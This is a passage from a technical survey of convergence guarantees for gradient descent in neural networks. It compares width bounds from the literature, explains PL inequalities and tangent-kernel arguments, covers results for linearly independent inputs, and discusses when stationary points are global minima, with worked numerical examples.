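1. At a random start, s is of order √λ_0, where λ_0 is again the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel.
2. The starting residual |z(0)| is of order √n, so the ball has a radius of order √(n/λ_0).
3. If the weights move by a distance D, J changes by at most a constant times ‖X‖D/√m, where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix of inputs.
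4. Inside the ball J therefore changes by at most order ‖X‖√n/√(mλ_0). This stays below s/2 if m is at least of order n‖X‖²/λ_0².

The quantity ‖X‖² measures how much the inputs point in the same direction. It is close to n if they are almost parallel, which gives a width of order n². For random directions with d ≤ n it is of order n/d, so the condition becomes md ≥ Cn², a lower bound on the number of parameters. If d ≥ n, ‖X‖² is of order one and a width of order n is enough. Du and colleagues had needed a width of order n⁴ for smooth activations. Part of the saving comes from confining the whole weight vector to a ball with a radius of order √n. Adding up the limits on individual neurons would give only a radius of order n.

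For ReLU networks on random inputs with d ≤ n, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi require m to be of order n⁴/d³, which is also of order n when d = n. Das and Golikov prove a width bound of order n²/λ_0² for smooth activations and any distinct inputs, which matches the worst case above, but their failure probability includes a term that shrinks only like the inverse of a logarithm.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also measured how much width training needs. They drew 100 random inputs on the unit sphere with random labels, varied m and d up to 25, and trained from ten random starts for each pair. Training began to succeed near the curve md = n, and the match was even closer with 200 inputs. Random data therefore probably require far less than the theorem's n². They warn that less favourable data may behave differently.

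Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, narrowed this gap by lowering the requirement to about n^(3/2) parameters for smooth activations, with both layers trained. They scaled each layer's random starting weights so that the starting loss falls below a threshold set by the singular values and smoothness of J. They also noted that the probability of success in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem does not approach one even at infinite width.

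### One wide layer

The early bounds for deep networks applied to every hidden layer. Zou and Gu reduced the required width from Allen-Zhu and colleagues' n²⁴ to n⁸L¹², mainly by bounding more tightly how far the weights move during training, but at n = 1,000 this is still at least 10²⁴ neurons per layer. A bigger change came from a proof that needs only one wide layer.

The simplest version is in Nguyen (2021), *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, which covers deep ReLU networks with all layers trained. Let F be the n × m matrix whose row i contains the outputs of the last hidden layer on example i, called the features of that example. If v is the vector of output weights, the predictions are Fv. The gradient of the loss with respect to v alone is −(2/n)Fᵀz, so

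|∇S|² ≥ (4/n²) zᵀFFᵀz ≥ (4/n) λ_min(FFᵀ) S.

This is a PL inequality whenever λ_min(FFᵀ) is positive. The tangent kernel is the sum of FFᵀ and a positive semidefinite matrix from the other layers, so those layers cannot weaken the bound. FFᵀ is the n × n Gram matrix of the features, and its smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when the n feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires m ≥ n. The wide layer is needed to map n inputs, which may be linearly dependent, to n independent feature vectors.

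Consider the inputs 1 and 2, which are linearly dependent because d = 1. A ReLU neuron with weight 1 and bias 0 outputs 1 and 2, and a neuron with weight 1 and bias −1 outputs 0 and 1. The inputs therefore have feature vectors (1, 0) and (2, 1), which are linearly independent. With these vectors as the rows of F, the eigenvalues of FFᵀ are 5.83 and 0.17, so the PL constant at these weights is at least 0.34. With only the first neuron, the features are 1 and 2, so λ_min(FFᵀ) = 0.

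If training changed only v, F would stay fixed and the proof would be complete, because fitting v is a least-squares problem. Since the earlier layers also move, Nguyen has to show that F does not degrade. The argument is an induction over the steps of gradient descent:

1. As long as the smallest singular value of F is at least half its starting value s_F, the loss shrinks by a fixed factor per step.
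2. The gradients then shrink geometrically as well, so the total distance each layer travels is at most a constant times |z(0)|/s_F², multiplied by the size of the inputs and of the other layers' weights.
3. A ReLU never changes its output by more than its input changes. F therefore moves by at most a known multiple of that distance.
4. If the starting weights make this multiple smaller than s_F/2, F stays well conditioned and the induction continues.

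Step 3 is much easier than the corresponding step for H because the features change continuously and Nguyen does not have to count the neurons that switch on or off.

Nguyen's theorem covers networks in which every layer trains, but the proof relies only on the output layer v to lower the loss. In each step, Nguyen bounds the effect of the earlier layers' movement as though it always raised the loss, and requires the decrease from training v to be larger.

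The width required of the last hidden layer depends on the initialization. If the output weights start at zero and all the hidden weights are multiplied by a large enough number, a width of n suffices, and the other hidden layers can have any constant width. Scaling up the hidden weights makes s_F² grow faster than the terms it has to dominate. LeCun initialization, the usual random scheme, draws each weight with variance equal to one over the number of inputs to its neuron. For two layers and d ≤ n, s_F² is then of order m, while the terms it must exceed are of order n√m, so m has to be of order n².

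For deeper networks, Nguyen states a bound of order n³, but the full condition multiplies n³ by the cube of d or of the other layers' width, whichever is larger. The bound stays close to n³ only if d and that width are both small powers of n, and with d = n it is at least n⁶. The two-layer bound also grows with d once d exceeds n, to order nd. High-dimensional inputs therefore make both conditions harder to satisfy, although they help in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's result.

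A year earlier, Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, put the wide layer directly after the input, which is closer to how practitioners shape their networks. The error signal has to pass back through all the narrow layers before it reaches the weights applied to the wide layer's output. To keep it from vanishing, they assume that the layers never widen towards the output, that the later weight matrices have full rank, and that the slope of the activation never falls below some γ > 0, which excludes ReLU and tanh. A width of n suffices if the second layer's weights start at or near zero and the later layers' weights start large, for example as scaled identity matrices. With LeCun's random initialization, the required width is of order n², times a factor that can grow exponentially with depth.

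Song and colleagues object that such special initializations lead to lazy training. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi had made a related point about any result with about n neurons. If the first layer of a two-layer network is random and frozen, fitting only the output weights by least squares is enough to interpolate generic data at a width of order n log²n. So reaching zero training loss at that width is not evidence that the hidden layers have learned anything.

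### Counting parameters instead of neurons

A layer of n neurons can have far more than n weights. In a two-layer network, the first layer has nd weights, or a million in the example with n = d = 1,000. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of weights by placing a narrow layer before the wide one. The last hidden layer has about n neurons, but the layer before it has only about log n, so about n log n weights connect them. For fixed depth and input dimension, the whole network needs about n parameters, up to logarithms. They compare this with an 18-layer residual network that has about 11 million parameters and fits data sets of 50,000 to 73,000 images. The n⁸ in earlier theorems would be about 4 × 10³⁷ at n = 50,000.

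Their theorem allows a separate step size for each parameter, and the proof sets the step size to zero for every layer except the last. Das and Golikov noticed this and concluded that the result amounts to linear regression on random features. They also gave a short proof that, with a suitable activation and bias terms, n random neurons are almost surely enough to fit the data when the inputs are distinct. So the abstract's phrase about optimising "all layers" refers to the quality of the minimum reached, and the theorem is not evidence about training the hidden layers.

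A proof for fewer than n neurons has to use the gradients with respect to the hidden weights. For the earlier inputs 1 and 2 and the single ReLU neuron with weight 1, bias 0 and output weight 1, FFᵀ is singular. But the gradients with respect to the neuron's weight and bias are (1, 1) at input 1 and (2, 1) at input 2, which are linearly independent. Adding their Gram matrix to FFᵀ gives a tangent kernel with entries 3, 5, 5 and 9. Its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.17, so it is positive definite even with one neuron and two examples.

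Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, applied this idea to deep networks, using the weights between the last two hidden layers, of widths m_1 and m_2. For each example, the gradient with respect to these weights contains every product of one of the m_1 outputs of the earlier layer and one of the m_2 derivatives of the prediction with respect to the later layer's pre-activations. This gradient has m_1m_2 entries, so n such gradients can be linearly independent when m_1m_2 is at least n, even if both widths are far smaller than n. With equal widths, about √n neurons per layer could be enough.

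They proved that λ_min(H) is then at least of order m_1m_2 with high probability at a standard random initialization. The result assumes a smooth activation, random inputs from a well-behaved distribution, and layers that widen by at most a constant factor from one to the next. They proved this bound only at initialization, and their convergence guarantee for gradient descent again needs specially chosen starting weights.

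The exact condition is that m_1m_2 grows faster than n log⁸n. At n = 50,000, log⁸n is about 190 million, so the condition requires widths in the millions, more than n. Ignoring constants, it is weaker than requiring width n only when n is above roughly 2 × 10¹¹. In experiments with three-layer sigmoid networks, λ_min(H) grew in proportion to the square of the width at ordinary sizes, so the large power of the logarithm probably comes from the proof.

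The table collects the bounds. The widths omit constants, logarithms and factors such as 1/λ_0⁴ that depend on the data.

| Result | Network | Layers trained | Assumption on the data | Width | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | first | no two inputs parallel | n⁶ | 2018 |
| Song and Yang | two layers, ReLU | first | no two inputs parallel | n⁴ | 2019 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | two layers, smooth | first | random directions, d ≤ n ≤ cd² | n²/d | 2019 |
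| Das and Golikov | two layers, smooth | first | distinct inputs | n² | 2019 |
| Zou and Gu | deep, ReLU | hidden | inputs a minimum distance apart | n⁸L¹² in every hidden layer | 2019 |
| Kawaguchi and Huang | three or more layers, smooth | output only | distinct inputs | n in the last hidden layer | 2019 |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | deep, smooth, slope at least γ | all | independent first-layer features | n in the first hidden layer (special start) | 2020 |
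| Nguyen | deep, ReLU | all | independent last-layer features | n in the last hidden layer (special start) | 2021 |
| Song and colleagues | two layers, smooth | both | standard assumptions | n^(3/2) parameters in total | 2021 |
| Bombari and colleagues | deep, smooth | all | random inputs | √n (special start) | 2022 |

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have mostly studied different questions instead of lowering these exponents. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) needs only one block near the output to be wider than nd and leaves the other layers unrestricted. Its step size does not have to shrink with the width, and the weights may move far from their initial values, but the theorem guarantees only that gradient descent comes near a stationary point. A separate result shows that exact stationary points are global minima outside an exceptional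 set of weights, but not that training avoids that set. The guarantee is thus closer to Mu and Klabjan's, which needs no width condition, than to those in the table.

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, made the constants explicit for a different step, the analysis of the network before training. At a random start, a wide network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs have nearly a joint Gaussian distribution. Celli bounds the distance from that distribution by a computable constant times 1/√m, where m is the width, under some extra conditions when there are several inputs. The weights need not be Gaussian, only independent with enough finite moments, and the depth may grow with the width, up to order (log m)^(1/3). A kernel proof could use such bounds to analyze the start of training, but they don't give a width at which gradient descent reaches zero loss.

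For classification, the required width can be much smaller. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) describes a 2020 theorem by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky that a width polylogarithmic in n suffices for two-layer ReLU networks with logistic loss, which is lower when a prediction has the correct sign. Such results assume that the two classes are well separated, and Song and colleagues point out that the results establish convergence on average over the steps. The results do not cover squared loss with arbitrary labels.

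### The parameter-counting limit

For squared loss with arbitrary labels there is a floor that no kernel proof can pass, because λ_min(H) is zero whenever p < n. A two-layer network without biases has m(d + 1) parameters, which gives

m ≥ n/(d + 1),

or a width of order n/d. With 1,000 examples in 10 dimensions this means at least 91 neurons. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 coordinates, it means 17.

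Kawaguchi and Huang proved a version that does not involve the kernel. As a network's p parameters range over a ball, its vectors of predictions on the n training examples form a set of limited volume. If p < n, this set cannot come arbitrarily close to every vector of labels. Every architecture with fewer than n parameters therefore has data sets that it cannot fit to arbitrary accuracy with bounded parameters.

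A positive λ_min(H) requires at least n parameters, but having that many does not guarantee it. If the activation is the identity and there are no biases, every output gradient is a linear function of the input, so H has rank at most d, however many neurons there are. For example, with inputs 1 and 2 and both labels equal to 1, such a network can only predict c and 2c for some number c, so its mean squared error is at least 0.1.

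A kernel that stays positive definite throughout training is not enough to prove convergence. Jakhmola (2025), in *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures*, argues that p ≥ n is enough for the loss to decay exponentially, for almost every starting point and data set. The theorem's activations include the identity, so the claim that the kernel is then almost always positive definite cannot hold as generally as stated. Where it does hold, the decay rate is the minimum of the smallest eigenvalue of H over a finite training time T, and this minimum may tend to zero as T grows. On any finite interval, a loss that starts falling at a positive speed and keeps falling satisfies an exponential bound with some positive rate, even if it later levels off far above zero.

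When d ≥ n, the counting limit allows a constant width, since even one neuron has more than n weights. Gradient descent can still fail with one neuron, because the one-neuron network that stalls from (1, −1) has d = n = 1. But unlike when d < n, the inputs can be linearly independent, so no hidden layer has to create that independence.

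## What changes when the inputs are linearly independent

If the inputs are linearly independent, a single neuron can fit any labels. Take the network f(x) = σ(u·x), with an activation that is strictly increasing and takes every real value. For each label y_i there is exactly one pre-activation t_i with σ(t_i) = y_i, so the network fits the data if its weight vector u solves the n linear equations

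u·x_i = t_i.

When no input is a linear combination of the others, these equations have a solution for every choice of the t_i. For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with labels 2 and −1. Suppose also that the activation is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, here 0.1. The pre-activations must be 2 and −10, and u = (2, −12) produces them.

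Linear regression can fit such data too, because u·x_i = y_i is a system of the same kind. Its loss is convex, so gradient descent finds a solution. The open question for a network is whether the activation and the later layers can stop training before the loss reaches zero.

### Splitting the kernel into data and network

The gradient of the output with respect to the weights of first-layer neuron r is q_r(x, w) x, the input times a single number. This number, the downstream factor, is the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's pre-activation. The formula follows from the chain rule, because raising the weight between input coordinate s and neuron r by ε raises the pre-activation by ε x_s. In a two-layer network with output weights c_r, the downstream factor is c_r σ'(w_r·x + b_r). In a deeper network, it is a sum over all paths from the neuron to the output, where each path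 contributes the product of the weights and activation slopes along it.

Chatterjee turns this into a lower bound on the tangent kernel H in four steps. Let v be any unit vector with n entries.

1. vᵀH v equals |Σ_i v_i g_i|², which is a sum of squares with one term per parameter. Dropping every parameter outside the first-layer weights can only make it smaller.
2. What remains is Σ_r |Σ_i v_i q_r(x_i, w) x_i|².
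3. λ_X is the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, so |Σ_i k_i x_i|² ≥ nλ_X Σ_i k_i² for any numbers k_i. With k_i = v_i q_r(x_i, w), the sum in step 2 is at least nλ_X Σ_r Σ_i v_i² q_r(x_i, w)².
4. The v_i² add up to 1, so each inner sum is at least the smallest of the n values q_r(x_i, w)².

The result is

λ_min(H(w)) ≥ n λ_X Σ_r min_i q_r(x_i, w)².

Inserting it into the earlier bound |∇S|²/S ≥ (4/n) λ_min(H) cancels the n and leaves

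|∇S|² ≥ 4 λ_X Σ_r min_i q_r(x_i, w)² · S.

The factor λ_X depends only on the inputs and stays fixed during training. The sum depends on the weights, and it is positive if at least one neuron has a non-zero downstream factor on every example. Neither factor requires a minimum width to be positive. Nguyen's proof needed at least n neurons to create independent feature vectors. Here the inputs are already independent, so that width is unnecessary.

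In the example with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the eigenvalues of XᵀX are 2.618 and 0.382. At the solution u = (2, −12) the slopes are 1 on the first input and 0.1 on the second, so the inequality gives λ_min(H) ≥ 0.382 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004. The kernel of the neuron's weights has entries 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.02, and its smallest eigenvalue is 0.0099, about 2.6 times the bound.

The bound in step 4 is looser than necessary. Swapping the two sums in step 3 gives the stronger bound n λ_X min_i Σ_r q_r(x_i, w)², which can be positive even when the nonzero downstream factors for different examples come from different neurons. If neuron 1 has factors 1 and 0 on two examples and neuron 2 has 0 and 1, the step 4 bound is zero and the stronger one is 2λ_X. The difference matters for the ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien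 and Bach, 2025) uses a bound of the stronger kind, so each example needs only one active neuron.

The split also explains why the one-neuron network that started from output weight 1 and first-layer weight −1 failed. Its downstream factor was the output weight, which training shrank to zero. The data did not cause the failure, since the single input x = 1 gives λ_X = 1.

### A guarantee at any width

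One way to rule out this failure is to keep the output weights fixed and use an activation that is never flat. Suppose a two-layer network has fixed output weights c_r, not all zero, and an activation whose slope is at least a > 0 everywhere. (In this section the letter a stands for the slope and c for output weights.) Then q_r² ≥ c_r² a² on every input and at all weights, and the inequality becomes

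|∇S|² ≥ 4 λ_X a² (Σ_r c_r²) S for every w.

This is a PL inequality on the whole weight space. Gradient flow reaches zero loss at a linear rate from every starting point and at every width, including m = 1.

Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), in *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees*, obtain it by following the loss through time. In the notation used here, and without biases, their calculation runs as follows:

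1. Under gradient flow, neuron r moves at velocity dw_r/dt = (2c_r/n) Σ_j z_j σ'(w_r·x_j) x_j, where z_j is the residual on example j.
2. The output on example i therefore changes at the rate Σ_r c_r σ'(w_r·x_i) x_i·dw_r/dt.
3. Substituting this into the derivative of S gives dS/dt = −(4/n²) Σ_r c_r² |Σ_i z_i σ'(w_r·x_i) x_i|².
4. The squared length is at least nλ_X Σ_i z_i² σ'(w_r·x_i)², which is at least nλ_X a² · nS.
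5. Hence dS/dt ≤ −4λ_X a² (Σ_r c_r²) S.

Gradient descent also converges if σ has bounded first and second derivatives. The loss never rises when the steps are small, so the residuals stay bounded, which bounds the curvature of the loss along the path.

The identity activation satisfies the condition with a = 1. The smooth version of the leaky ReLU that Chatterjee uses, ax + (1 − a) log(1 + eˣ) − (1 − a) log 2, also satisfies it because its slope lies between a and 1. Chen and colleagues also list cubic activations, but the slope of x³ is zero at the origin, so the condition holds only for variants such as x³ + x.

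In this proof, unlike those for wide networks, the weights can move far from their starting values, because the inequality holds everywhere. Chen and colleagues divide the output by m, as in the mean-field scaling, and give every output weight the size ĉ before that division. They show that the pre-activations must move, on average over the neurons, by at least the change in the output divided by the product of ĉ and the activation's largest slope. With ĉ = 1 and slopes of at most 1, changing a prediction by 1 moves the pre-activations by at least 1 on average, at any width. Dividing by m makes Σ_r c_r² equal to ĉ²/m, which would slow training in wide networks, but they also speed up time by a factor of m, so the rate doesn't depend on width.

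The result applies only when the output weights stay fixed during training. Training them would not lower λ_min(H) at any given w, but the c_r could then shrink, as the output weight did in the failing run. Chen and colleagues leave trained output weights and biases to future work.

*PC Layer* (2026) gives a related argument for deep networks with identity activations whose layers do not widen towards the output. It assumes that the inputs are linearly independent, which lets a linear map fit all labels, and derives a PL inequality. The smallest singular values of the later weight matrices replace the downstream factors, so the PL constant is positive only while those matrices stay well conditioned. Deep networks with non-linear activations need a further argument to keep the downstream factors away from zero.

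A similar result holds for classification. Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, train two-layer leaky ReLU networks with fixed output weights of +1 and −1 on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), with labels y = ±1. If some hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes, gradient descent with small starting weights and small steps reaches zero loss after finitely many steps, and the theorem sets no minimum width. With the largest step size they allow, the number of steps is at most of order

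n |w*|² R²/a²,

where R is the length of the longest input and w* is the shortest vector with y_i w*·x_i ≥ 1 for every example. Width cancels out. Linearly independent inputs make the classes separable whatever the labels, and then |w*|² ≤ 1/λ_X, because the vector that solves y_i w·x_i = 1 exactly is at most that long. So λ_X and a² control the speed here as well. Separability is a weaker requirement than independence, since it can hold for particular labels when d < n.

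### Ten orthonormal inputs and one neuron

When the inputs are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the whole training run can be written down. Let the network be f(x) = cσ(u·x) with c fixed. The numbers u_i = u·x_i are then independent coordinates of u, and the loss is

S = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − cσ(u_i))².

Each term contains its own variable. Gradient flow solves n separate problems at once and never changes the part of u at right angles to all the inputs. The residual on example i obeys

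dz_i/dt = −(2c²/n) σ'(u_i)² z_i,

so it shrinks at a rate of at least 2c²a²/n, and its square at least twice as fast. The PL constant is 4c²a²/n. The general formula agrees, because XᵀX is the identity matrix and λ_X = 1/n.

For n = 10, a = 0.1 and c = 1, the constant is 0.004, which guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of 100 within about 1,150 units of time. The actual time depends on the labels. Suppose the activation is the leaky ReLU, the neuron starts at u = 0, and nine labels are 1 and one is −1. The nine positive examples lie on the side with slope 1, so their squared errors decay at a rate of 0.4 and fall to a hundredth of their initial value after 11.5 units. The negative example lies on the side with slope 0.1, where the rate is 0.004. After 11.5 units its squared error is still 95% of its initial value, and the total loss is about 0.10. The loss takes about 580 units to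 fall to 0.01.

The factor 1/n comes from averaging the loss, and a larger step can make up for it. With step size n/(2c²), which is 5 here, each step multiplies the negative example's residual by 1 − a² = 0.99 for any n, and about 230 steps reduce its squared error a hundredfold. The factor a² remains, and a much larger step would be too large for the examples on the steep side.

### Dropping the assumptions

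Without linear independence, a small network may be unable to fit the data. For example, suppose d = 1, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the labels are 1 and −1. Then XᵀX has entries 1, 2, 2 and 4, so λ_X is zero. A single neuron with no bias, input weight u, output weight c and an increasing activation σ with σ(0) = 0 predicts cσ(u) and cσ(2u). These predictions never have opposite signs, so at least one is off by 1 or more, and the loss S is at least ½ for all weights. Adding neurons does not help with the leaky ReLU, because every such network without biases satisfies f(2) = 2f(1), which makes S at least 0.9.

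Adding a bias fixes this example. With u = −11 and b = 12, the pre-activations are 1 and −10, and the leaky ReLU returns the labels exactly. A first-layer bias acts like an extra input coordinate that equals 1 for every example, and the extended inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1) are linearly independent. In the kernel, first-layer biases add a matrix of ones to XᵀX. Chatterjee's networks have biases, but the proof drops their contribution in step 1. This matters when the data are centered, which is a common way to prepare data. Centering subtracts the average input from every input, so the centered inputs sum to zero. They are therefore linearly dependent, and λ_X is zero however large d is. The matrix of ones adds back exactly the direction that centering removes, so with biases the kernel can still be positive definite.

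A bias adds only one dimension. With a third input, 3, and labels 1, −1 and 1, a single neuron again cannot fit the data, because its output can only rise or only fall as x grows. Fitting these labels takes more neurons, and the hidden layer has to provide the linear independence that the inputs lack.

With a fixed output weight c, a bounded activation σ limits which labels a neuron can fit, even when the inputs are linearly independent. For σ = tanh, the output cσ(u·x) stays between −|c| and |c|, so fitting a label of 3 requires |c| > 3. If c = 1 and the labels are 3 and −1, S stays above 2. Chatterjee's version of the one-neuron construction therefore first chooses c large enough that every y_i/c lies in the range of σ.

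Larger output weights also keep the downstream factor away from zero. At a fit of the label 3, the slope of tanh is 1 − (3/c)², and the downstream factor is c times that slope:

| Output weight c | Pre-activation needed | Slope | Downstream factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2.06 | 0.063 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.999 | 99.9 |

With c = 100, the neuron's weights barely have to change, and its output is almost linear in them over that range, as in lazy training with a large output scale.

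For tanh, no output weight gives a PL inequality everywhere, because a neuron with a pre-activation of 10 has a slope of about 10⁻⁸ however large its error is. Convergence therefore depends on the starting point. For activations whose slope can approach or equal zero, Chen and colleagues have to show that enough neurons stay where the slope is large, and they require output weights ĉ of at least a constant times the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Dana and colleagues object that this forces large output weights when n is large.

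### How slow the guarantee can be

A positive λ_X can be extremely small. The standard test case is a matrix X with independent random entries of mean zero and variance 1. Han (2024), in *The smallest singular value for rectangular random matrices with Lévy entries*, recalls the classical result that the smallest singular value of X, divided by √n, tends to √(d/n) − 1 as n grows with d/n fixed above 1. λ_X is the square of that ratio, so it tends to (√(d/n) − 1)². This limit is 1 at d = 4n and falls to zero as d/n approaches 1.

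The limit is too coarse for square matrices, and Rudelson and Vershynin (2010) survey the finer results in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*. The smallest singular value of an n × n matrix of this kind is typically of order 1/√n, so λ_X is of order 1/n². Alan Edelman showed that, for Gaussian entries, the probability that the smallest singular value is below ε/√n tends to 1 − exp(−ε − ε²/2). The median of λ_X is therefore about 0.3/n², and one data set in ten has a λ_X below 0.01/n².

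The table shows how this affects the guarantee for n = 1,000, one neuron with c = 1, and slope at least 0.1. The last column gives the time by which the PL inequality guarantees that the loss has fallen by a factor of 100.

| Input dimension d | Typical λ_X | Guaranteed time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0000003 | 390 million |
| 1,100 | 0.0024 | 48,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.17 | 670 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 115 |

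Increasing the input dimension d from 1,000 to 1,100 improves the guarantee about eight-thousandfold. *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix* (2008) gives a single lower bound, of order √d − √(n − 1), that holds for all dimensions. A larger step size can't make up for the weak guarantee at d = n. The largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n limits the step, and it is about 4 at d = n and about 9 at d = 4n, so the step can be only about twice as large at d = n.

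Training may still be much faster than the guarantee, which assumes that the whole residual points in the worst direction. For a linear neuron (a = 1 and c = 1) with d = n = 1,000, random labels and a start at zero, only a few of the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n are tiny, and the loss is spread about equally over all 1,000 eigenvectors. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues, the share of the loss remaining after time t is about 1/(2√(πt)). It falls to 1% after about 800 units of time, whereas the guarantee for this neuron is 3.9 million. Fitting every example exactly also requires fitting the slow directions, and the small λ_X does describe that last phase of training.

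Chen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs of dimension d = 20 with random labels. The loss fell at a nearly linear rate for n = 20 and also for n = 40, where the inputs cannot be linearly independent. Convergence slowed as n grew, but with no sharp break. Linear independence is thus a sufficient condition for convergence, and networks with more neurons can converge without it.

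### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Papers on this regime use several similar-sounding conditions on the data. The weakest is d ≥ n. The inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) satisfy it with d = n = 3, but they are linearly dependent because the third is the sum of the first two. Linear independence, which means that λ_X is positive, implies d ≥ n. When d ≥ n, inputs drawn from a distribution with a density are linearly independent with probability one.

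The guaranteed rate is useful only if the inputs are well conditioned, meaning that λ_X is not small compared with the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. For random inputs, this requires d to exceed n by a constant factor.

Near-orthogonality is a much stronger condition than linear independence. Dana and colleagues define it using the matrix of inner products between different inputs, which is XᵀX with its diagonal set to zero. For inputs of length 1 and labels of equal size, every eigenvalue of this matrix must be below 1/√n in absolute value. They prove that random inputs satisfy the condition with high probability when d is at least a constant times n². Karhadkar and colleagues report that earlier work on networks that fit noisy labels needed d of order n² log n, while their own results need only d of order n.

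The last two conditions can differ greatly. Suppose ten inputs have length 1 and their pairwise inner products all equal ½. The eigenvalues of XᵀX are 0.5 and 5.5, so λ_X is 0.05, half the value for orthonormal inputs, and the guaranteed convergence for leaky ReLU networks is only twice as slow. But the off-diagonal part of XᵀX has an eigenvalue of 4.5, and near-orthogonality allows at most 0.32, which would require inner products below about 0.035. Random Gaussian inputs with d = 4n, scaled to length 1, are also well conditioned but far from nearly orthogonal. They satisfy near-orthogonality only when d is above roughly 4n², or 4 million coordinates for 1,000 examples.

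Dana and colleagues need the stronger condition because they use ReLU neurons, which can switch off. Linear independence makes the data factor positive, but the examples can still interfere with one another until no neuron is active on some example.

### Where d ≥ n occurs

Chatterjee names two settings in which the condition can be natural. One is high-dimensional statistics, where a study might record thousands of genes in a few hundred patients. The other is training on top of a feature map that sends the inputs to a higher-dimensional space. He makes no claim for the usual setting of deep learning, where n is far larger than d. At most 3,072 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can be linearly independent, because each image has only 3,072 coordinates.

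A feature map must increase the number of independent directions, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates it outputs. Chen and colleagues try a quadratic map that turns a 30-coordinate input into all 900 products of two coordinates. Products such as x_1x_2 and x_2x_1 are equal, so only 465 of the 900 are distinct, and 600 examples would still be linearly dependent after the map.

Their other map is a layer of D random neurons that training leaves unchanged. If no two inputs are parallel and the activation is the ReLU, the outputs of this layer are linearly independent with high probability once D is large enough, whatever the original d. Their theorem then shows that gradient flow on the next layer alone drives the loss to zero at a linear rate. The result requires D to be at least of order n² log n/λ², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix of the random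 features. For 1,000 examples that is more than a million neurons, so this map brings back the large width that was unnecessary with high-dimensional inputs.

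## When every stationary point is a global minimum, and why that does not prove convergence

The guarantee at any width required fixed output weights. If the output weights also train, the downstream factors can shrink to zero, and no PL inequality holds on the whole weight space. Linear independence still limits where the gradient can vanish, and so where training can stop. Results about stationary points describe the shape of the loss over all weights, but not the path that training takes. They are older than the convergence proofs, and some of them don't require large width.

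### Where the gradient can vanish

The gradient of S with respect to the weights of first-layer neuron r is

−(2/n) Σ_i z_i q_r(x_i, w) x_i.

This is a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, it can be zero only if every coefficient is zero, so at a stationary point

z_i q_r(x_i, w) = 0 for every example i and every first-layer neuron r.

The network therefore fits example i exactly, or all the downstream factors are zero on that example. The size of λ_X controlled the speed in the split inequality, but here λ_X only needs to be positive.

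In a two-layer network with output weights a_r, the downstream factor is a_r times the slope of the activation. If the slope is positive everywhere, as for tanh, a stationary point with positive loss must have every a_r equal to zero. Such points exist even when d ≥ n. For example, the one-neuron network f(x) = aσ(u·x) with σ(0) = 0 has a stationary point at a = 0, u = 0. The derivative with respect to u contains the factor a, and the derivative with respect to a contains the factor σ(0), so both vanish. The loss there is the average of the y_i², which is positive unless all labels are zero.

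These points are saddles. Let G(u) = Σ_i z_i σ(u·x_i) at any stationary point of a two-layer network where all a_r = 0 and the residuals z_i are not all zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to a_1 is −(2/n) G(u_1), so G(u_1) = 0. But the gradient of G at u_1 is Σ_i z_i σ'(u_1·x_i) x_i, which is non-zero because the inputs are linearly independent. Moving u_1 slightly can therefore make G(u_1) non-zero, and a small a_1 of the same sign then lowers the loss. So with linearly independent inputs and an activation of positive slope, a two-layer network with one output has no spurious local minima at any width.

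The positive slope is essential. For a single ReLU neuron with x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is (a·max(u, 0) − 1)², a function that also appears in *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity* (2023). For every u < 0, the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. If the initial u is drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, gradient descent therefore stays at its starting point in half of all runs.

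### Rank conditions for deeper networks

Gori and Tesi (1992), in *On the problem of local minima in backpropagation*, gave conditions of this type for networks with several layers. Their abstract describes the result as convergence of backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients layer by layer, and names linearly separable classes as a case where it holds. The theorem itself is about stationary points. Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, restate it for squared loss and a bounded activation with positive slope that approaches its limits in a prescribed way. Write W_k for the weight matrix into layer k, m_k for the number of neurons in that layer, and X̃ for the matrix of inputs with an extra coordinate 1 for the bias. A stationary point is a global minimum if

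1. rank(W_k) = m_k for every layer k from 2 to L, and
2. the derivatives of the loss with respect to the first-layer pre-activations must all be zero whenever their combinations with the columns of X̃ are zero.

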